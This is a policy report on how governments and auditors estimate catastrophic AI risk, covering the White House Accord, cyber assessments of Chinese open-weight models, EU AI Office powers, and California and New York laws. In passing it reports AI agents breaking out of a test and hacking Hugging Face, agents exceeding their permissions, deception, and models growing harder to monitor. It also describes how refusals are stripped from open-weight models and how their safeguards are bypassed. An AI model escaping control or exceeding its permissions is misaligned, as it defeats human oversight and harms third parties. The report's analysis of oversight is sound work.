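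### The Accord and its auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

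The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

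The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* partly describes the controls, which should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These requirements are directly relevant to loss of control and to the summer's break-ins. An auditor with access to a company's logs could count how often its agents exceeded their permissions, which government testers cannot do from outside.

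However, the companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the Accord. The minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met its own standard without asking whether that standard kept the chance of disaster low enough.

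Payment by the client doesn't by itself make an audit worthless. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, sets rules on auditors' independence, and has a public board inspect the auditing firms. The Accord's auditors have no comparable protection against a client who prefers a more lenient firm. The draft Great American AI Act would provide some of that protection by having the centre license auditors. For the NSA's tests, the Federation of American Scientists would go further and use research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work. It acknowledges that this would add time and cost.

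The centre had not published a risk estimate before the Accord, so the Accord does not replace one. It gives auditors chosen by the companies the first regular access to the evidence needed for such an estimate. If their reports go only to company boards, the centre will be no better informed. If the administration required the auditors to give the centre their raw counts of incidents and failed controls, government staff could judge the risk themselves.

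In the statement of 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is the statement's only official judgement about danger. It does not rule out a slow threat or one confined to a few important systems, and it gives no probability for either.

### Independence from companies and from the government

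An agency can be free of developers' influence and still depend on the politicians who oversee it. In June the Commerce Department acted against a developer's wishes, but its own experts had little influence on the decision and could not publish what they knew. Private auditors depend instead on the company they audit, which chooses them and decides what they see, though officials can't easily rewrite their reports.

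| Assessors | What the developer can do | What the administration can do |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre | Withhold models or records | Replace its director, stop publication, change its priorities |
| The NSA, under the June order | Decline to take part | Keep the tests and results secret |
| Auditors under the Accord | Choose the auditor and agree the scope | Press the company informally |
| METR at Anthropic | Choose the evaluator and require narrow redactions | Press the company or METR informally |

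A legal right to models and usage records would make the centre less dependent on developers, but would not stop an administration from suppressing its report. To prevent that, Congress could give the director a fixed term, require publication by a set date, and let the centre send its full findings to a congressional committee with security clearance. Transformer reports that writing the centre into law would help protect it from political influence, although a president who disliked its work could still appoint a more compliant director.

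Political pressure is also harder for readers to correct for than commercial pressure. A company that wants to sell a model will usually prefer a low estimate of its risk, so a sceptical reader can assume that the true figure is higher. An administration might want a low figure for an industry it is promoting, or a high one for a company it is fighting. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June controls were part of the same dispute, though allies of the administration denied this. Sacks was warning that restricting American models could cause the country to lose its lead in AI. If the centre had published an estimate in June without scenarios or evidence, readers would not have known whether to adjust it up or down.

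## Government assessments of Chinese open-weight models

A government can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, and the US centre published assessments of four of them between May and September, one jointly with AISI. If lack of access were the main reason institutes don't estimate risk, these assessments should have come closest to estimating it.

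### The four assessments

All four appeared under the centre's earlier name, CAISI.

| Model | Released (2026) | Report | Days between | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 1 May | 30 at most | About eight months behind the best American models overall |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | 17 July | 31 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 |
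| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 23 July | 7 | Far below the best American models in cyber, but above GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | 17 September | 34 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 32 per cent on 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. CAISI extrapolated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. The model almost matched the two American models in mathematics. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI's tests, some of which had never been public, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

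The assessment of GLM-5.2 went further into cyberattacks, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available marks, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused when the task was to build an exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail, but not accuracy. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later.

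Kimi K3 is a partial exception to full access because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and based their overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, where Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best American models achieved in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones range, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the range once in ten attempts. AISI planned to retest the model after the weights were released, but its blog listed no follow-up by late October.

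Z.ai was itself worried enough about GLM-5.3 that it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their view of the model's hacking ability agrees with the centre's.

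### A score that rose fourteenfold

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 independently, but its first run greatly understated the model's ability. That run of ExploitBench scored the model 0.61 out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff read the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks of the most serious grade in 8 tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8.

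The corrected score is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai published. The US centre reported about 9.8, but it took the best of three tries at each task. Without those other figures, or a staff member who found the result odd, the Japanese institute could have reported that one of the world's most capable open-weight models was almost harmless. Full access does not protect testers from this kind of mistake, but it did let them repeat the test without asking Z.ai for more time.

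### How the institutes measure the lag

AISI compares each open-weight model with the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI based its published gap of four to seven months on these two results.

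The earlier gap of six to ten months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The gap has plausibly narrowed, but the recent figure depends on very few models. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not led the field in cyber. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

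The US centre uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 7 per cent of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Plotting the scores against release dates shows how long ago American models reached DeepSeek's level.

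CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, while AISI estimated five months on short cyber tasks. The estimates are compatible because cyber counts for only a fifth of CAISI's overall score. The choice of test affects later estimates too. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, matches GLM-5.3 with closed models from six to seven months earlier. On ExploitBench alone, the gap looks shorter. GLM-5.3 scored 52 per cent of the maximum in the Japanese institute's test, compared with the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months before GLM-5.3. The two institutes used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, but by September anyone could download a model that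 scored close to it on this test.

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters to a risk estimate because it affects how many attackers can use an ability. Suppose that 20 criminal groups want to use AI to break into hospitals, and that account checks and filters on closed models stop 18 of them. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, all 20 can use it, even though the best AI in the world has not improved. An institute can use the lag to estimate roughly when this will happen, but it would still have to find out how many such groups there are.

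### What possession of the weights allows

An institute that has a model's weights can run the model as often as it can afford, train it further, remove its tendency to refuse requests, and publish the results without the developer's permission. With a closed model, testers depend on the developer for most of this.

The US centre, CAISI, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. It did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it acknowledged that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This probably made little difference to the cyber results, since GLM-5.2 had already complied with requests to build exploits. It could matter a great deal in biology, because a group planning an attack with a pathogen could remove the refusals first,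 and CAISI's test doesn't show what they could then learn from the model.

The equipment is expensive for a person but not for a government. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the model's page in Dell's section of Hugging Face, gives its size as 753 billion parameters and lists servers that can run it. In the compressed form that CAISI used, each parameter takes up one byte, so the parameters alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six, and a standard server holds eight.

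The tests are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The Japanese institute estimated a cost of $679 for all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3. At these prices an institute could afford to search for rare behaviour, though none of the four assessments reports such a search. The 30,000-run search that would cost about $5 million with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1.4 million with GLM-5.2 and $36,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

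Attackers have the same freedoms. AISI points out that a company can't monitor downloaded copies, ban their users or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. Because a mistaken release can't be undone, a yearly probability of harm would have to cover every later year in which the model was still useful to attackers.

### What the weights do not reveal

The weights don't contain a readable record of the training data. This limits what testers can conclude from ExploitBench, because its flaws are already public. GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of the fixes, or even of working attacks. The Japanese institute said that it could not tell remembered solutions from new ones, and that its results did not show that the model could find unknown flaws. It also tested V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser.

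The weights also do not show who is using a model or for what, and Z.ai can see only what customers do on its own service. Investigators sometimes find a private copy after an attack. The Japanese institute cited reports of attackers who had installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked, which also saved them from paying for chips.

Police and intelligence agencies could collect and count cases of attacks traced to a model. The count would miss attacks that nobody traced, but it would be a first step towards estimating the number of attempts.

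### No estimate of likelihood

The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give no probability of harm, and the centre's published headline on GLM-5.3 is also about capability. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it access and directs it to attack. AISI's July analysis concludes that defenders have little time to prepare. These warnings are useful, but neither includes an estimate of how many attacks to expect.

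The Japanese institute came a little closer to estimating risk. It suggested that companies combine test results like these with existing information on each software flaw, including a standard estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. A company would check which flaw the model had used, whether its own systems had that flaw and whether outsiders could reach them, then decide what to fix first. Unlike a benchmark score, this connects a model's ability to a particular company's exposure. But the method ranks repairs and doesn't estimate the chance of a disaster, and the institute had not tested whether it improved the ranking.

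An institute therefore needs more than access to a model to turn a capability score into a probability. Open-weight models should be the easiest case for a risk estimate, because SaferAI's assumption that attackers have full use of a model is nearly true of them. An institute could apply SaferAI's method to GLM-5.3 and publish the result without any company's consent.

Several things may explain why none has done so in public. The reports came out within five weeks of each model's release, but working through a single scenario can take experts a month of part-time work, and the US centre has few staff. Neither government appears to have asked for a probability. Officials may also have made estimates and kept them secret. Any of these would also prevent a public estimate for a closed model, even if its developer gave full access.

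Access to closed models still matters. Open-weight models trail the frontier, so an institute can't use tests of them to tell a minister what the next closed model will be able to do. It could use those tests to practise estimating risk, for example by forecasting how many attacks investigators will have identified as using GLM-5.3 by the end of 2027.

### The influence of a trade and security mandate

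CAISI's choice of subjects fits its instructions, which include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and assessing the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The last assessment devoted to an American model on NIST's list of the centre's publications appears to be a joint test with AISI in December 2024. In June, the White House told the centre to pause its public reports on models. Three of the four reports on Chinese models came out after that, so in practice the pause seems to have applied to American ones. The centre published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in July, but only as comparisons in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

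That assessment also covers Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, which have little to do with safety. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro compares prices as well as abilities. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was more openly competitive, stating that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. A reader could reasonably suspect that the centre was trying to discourage customers from buying Chinese models.

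CAISI would have good answers to a charge that trade interests bias its assessments of Chinese models. The best open-weight models were Chinese, so a tester with no interest in trade would have chosen much the same ones. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. It has also published findings favourable to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Other governments' institutes have reported similar results. The Japanese institute's corrected score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 21.0 per cent, against CAISI's 21.4, and AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its short cyber tasks.

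These answers are convincing about the accuracy of the scores, but less convincing about CAISI's choice of what to measure. Choosing benchmarks in advance does not make the choice neutral, and outsiders can't check the ones CAISI keeps private, although secrecy also prevents developers from training on them. An estimate of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones is useful to an official thinking about competition or export controls. Someone estimating catastrophic risk would want to know how much GLM-5.2, with its refusals removed, helps a novice with the laboratory work for a dangerous virus, and would care little about a model's nationality, price or skill at school mathematics. CAISI could start a trial to measure this help with the copy of the model it already has.

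## Bodies with legal powers: the EU AI Office, California and New York

The European Commission can order an AI company to hand over documents, open its models to testers and withdraw a dangerous model from sale. AISI and the US centre have none of these powers. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, which has about 40 people working on AI safety. In the first four months, the Office sent developers many questions but announced no evaluation of a model. California and New York also have laws on catastrophic AI risk, but under these the states mostly receive summaries of developers' own conclusions.

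### Documents, models and fines

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls in this category. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among the risks loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to what a risk estimate needs.

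Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. This probably covers records of misuse, since a company can hardly show that it has reduced a risk without evidence of how people use its model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The second purpose is more useful for a risk estimate, because the Office does not have to suspect the company of breaking the law. The Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, before an evaluation, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

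The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines it runs on and every level of access that employees have. Officials can set a minimum connection speed so that a company can't obstruct long tests by slowing the model down, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. AISI has to negotiate for these things, and METR has employee-like access at Anthropic only because Anthropic offered it.

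If the Office finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it demand safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

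These powers would give an EU estimate the strongest kind of independence from developers, at least in gathering evidence. The Commission must protect business secrets, so it could probably publish its probability estimate and reasoning but not the company records it had used. But none of the four provisions requires the Office to produce such an estimate.

### Models outside the market

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. As of 27 July, the official text of Article 92 showed no changes from the Omnibus.

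It is less clear which models the powers cover. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July. Euronews asks in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers a model that escapes in this way, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. A company could argue that it was only running a test, and the Commission could reply that an agent attacking another company over the internet is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

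This dispute matters a great deal for estimating the risk of loss of control, because much of the evidence about it concerns models that companies use internally before release. If the narrower reading is right, the Office's powers are weakest where it most needs them to make an estimate. Its powers could be similarly weak over models that developers don't offer in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced only for American organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission refused in September to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

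### Four months of questions

In May 2026, the Commission did not yet have any powers and relied on companies to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. AISI had published its own test results on Mythos in April.

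The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, which took up some of the Office's limited capacity.

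OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews's reporting. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI and the US centre have no right to demand a full count of incidents.

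A European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it had not announced any such action, or a fine against a developer. This fits its guidance on the new powers, in which the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions fall short.

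Some campaigners want the EU AI Office to move faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". In November three other research and campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations. But four months is too short to conclude that the Office won't use its powers. The Commission opened cases within months of the EU's rules for large online platforms taking effect in 2023, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing those rules also had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law.

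### Staff, money and contracts

Counts of the Office's safety staff in 2026 vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares the number was 38, out of 145 in the whole Office. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the number was more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

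Britain's AISI has well over twice as many technical staff as the EU AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's 2025 budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million AISI started with, and only about a quarter of the Office's staff work on safety. At least two employees left for AISI in 2025. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

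The Commission buys some of the expertise it lacks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender in six parts, covering subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, includes a standard risk assessment procedure, uplift studies, and cloud computing for tests of AI agents. Nobody has published a figure for the Office's own computing capacity. This may not matter much for closed models, because the Commission can require a company to make its own machines fast enough for the tests.

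The contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes closer to commissioning a risk estimate than anything AISI or the US centre is known to have done. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, will lead the work for three years, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which developed the six-step method for estimating yearly harm from test results. They will hold workshops with the Office to produce scenarios, risk models and thresholds, and then test AI models against them. The Office could therefore start with a disaster scenario and work out which tests it needs, whereas most institutes start with the tests.

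However, the contract does not guarantee a probability estimate, and its budget is small. €9 million divided equally among six subjects over three years is €500,000 a year per subject. At the US centre's cost per technical employee, including overheads, that would pay for fewer than two people. One good trial with volunteers could use up much of it.

### The scientific panel

Sixty outside experts advise the Office. The European Commission announced their appointment, for two-year terms, on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least one of them, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, has worked on the missing step of turning test results into a probability. SaferAI's researchers cite her formula for the probability of a harmful event.

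The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members to support an alert, or 31 people on a full panel. If 20 members agree, a member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Office may refuse. Members can start work on an alert at any time. The Commission pays them for tasks the Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

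The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. The rules require the panel to publish its opinions unless they would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests. That is a stronger presumption of openness than the US centre has, although the exception for "strategic interests" could be used to withhold an awkward finding.

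The Commission can also appoint panel members or other specialists to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but leaves fewer candidates, because the people with the most experience testing closed models often gained it through agreements with the companies. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have such agreements with OpenAI.

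### The estimates that developers make

The EU already requires many developers to estimate catastrophic risk themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

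Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must model how harm could occur, test the AI model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain why. They record the results in a Model Report, which they must normally give the Office by the time they release the model in Europe.

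So the Office should receive developers' estimates of catastrophic risk for most of the leading Western models. But the Code lets companies choose the format. One company could comply by writing that the risk of a major cyberattack is "moderate", and another by giving a 1 to 5 per cent chance of €1 billion to €10 billion of damage. The Office could question the second company about each number, but it would learn little from the first company's answer, and it could not rank the two models by danger. A company may also decide whether the risk is acceptable using capability thresholds it has set itself, in which case the estimate might not affect whether it releases the model.

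Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but won't show officials the judgements behind a company's results, such as what it means by "safe" or when it decided to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, which companies would have to disclose but would remain free to make. The list would help the Office find out why two estimates differed but not which was right, so officials would still need to repeat some of the work. The timing makes this difficult, because a report that arrives on launch day leaves the Office no time for its own tests before people start using the model.

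### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Much like the draft Great American AI Act, the law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

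California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new model. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These internal-use summaries cover the models that outside testers know least about. They could give California regular information on loss-of-control risk before a model reaches the public, which the EU's Model Reports might not provide.

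Developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for fires, earthquakes and floods. The office knows how to plan for rare disasters, but SB 53 does not require it to employ anyone who can test an AI model. The law also does not entitle it to the model, the full assessment or the logs. A developer can leave probabilities out of its summary. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries, so outside experts can't check them on the office's behalf. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a tiny sum for these companies.

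Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not qualify as a loss of control and might not qualify as deception. Near misses are most of the available data on such a rare risk, so California's count will leave out much of what an analyst would want. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, without naming the companies.

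New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to follow California's law more closely, so New York should receive similar information from developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law creates an office for AI in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department may suit this work better than an emergency service would, because it is used to questioning companies' own models of rare losses, though how well it does this with AI will depend on whom it hires.

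### Legal rights and expertise

| Body | What it can compel | Staff able to test models | Developers' risk estimates it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, records and access to models, within the Act's scope | About 40 in the safety unit, plus contractors | Probability and severity, in a format the developer chooses |
| California's emergency office | Summaries and incident reports | None required by law | Summaries, including for internal use |
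| New York's AI office | Incident reports and other disclosures, from 2027 | Not yet known | Probably much like California's |
| AISI | Nothing | More than 100 technical staff | Whatever developers share |

The case for legal rights is that skill cannot make up for missing evidence. AISI's testers could not test the models they did not receive in September. If the Act covers internal research, the Commission might be able to demand even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the speed of AI progress. A right to records also lets an agency ask for the same data every quarter and see whether a risk is growing.

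People who put expertise first can point out that an agency has to know what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. Japan's institute, for example, at first badly underrated GLM-5.3 despite having full access to it. A small team with broad powers could also receive more documents than it can review. If eight companies each released five models a year and each of the EU's 38 safety staff spent two weeks on every Model Report, the reports would take each person 80 weeks a year, leaving no time for tests.

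An invented example shows why an estimate needs both company records and good tests. Suppose criminals make between 10 and 1,000 attempts a year at a certain attack with a model's help, and each attempt has between a 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successes a year is then between 0.01 and 100. If the company's records narrow the attempts to between 90 and 110, the range is still 0.09 to 11. The range is the same if good tests instead narrow the chance of success to between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent. With both, it shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.2. Even then, the Commission, unlike the British and American governments, has no spy agency of its own and would have to ask member states what they know about attackers.

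So far, AISI's expertise has produced more that the public can use than the AI Office's legal powers have. AISI has published detailed tests of the leading models, while the AI Office has published no test of its own on a frontier model. This comparison favours AISI because it had nearly three years' head start and developers had reasons to cooperate with it. The comparison is also a poor guide to what each body knows privately, since the Office may already hold incident counts and risk estimates that AISI has never seen.

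The EU's position may be easier to improve than AISI's, because Article 92 lets the EU use outside testers, whereas AISI can't hire outsiders to supply the legal powers it lacks. But American pressure interrupted AISI's access, and it could also weaken the EU's resolve. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". If such threats make the Commission hesitate to fine an American company, it may also hesitate to publish a high estimate of the danger from that company's models.

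## How governments estimate other catastrophic risks

The US government uses its own models to estimate how often a serious accident would occur at each of the country's nuclear power plants. The British government publishes a likelihood for a catastrophic pandemic. Neither appears to have published a likelihood for an AI catastrophe, although both have assessed AI as a danger to the public.

### Two models of every reactor

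The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects America's civilian reactors. Plant owners keep detailed computer models of how accidents could happen. The NRC has its own, usually simpler model of each operating plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) counts 67 of these models. NRC staff use them to judge how serious a fault was and to check the owners' calculations.

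The main result of a SPAR model is the core damage frequency, the average number of accidents per year that would damage the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) explains that analysts calculate it with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

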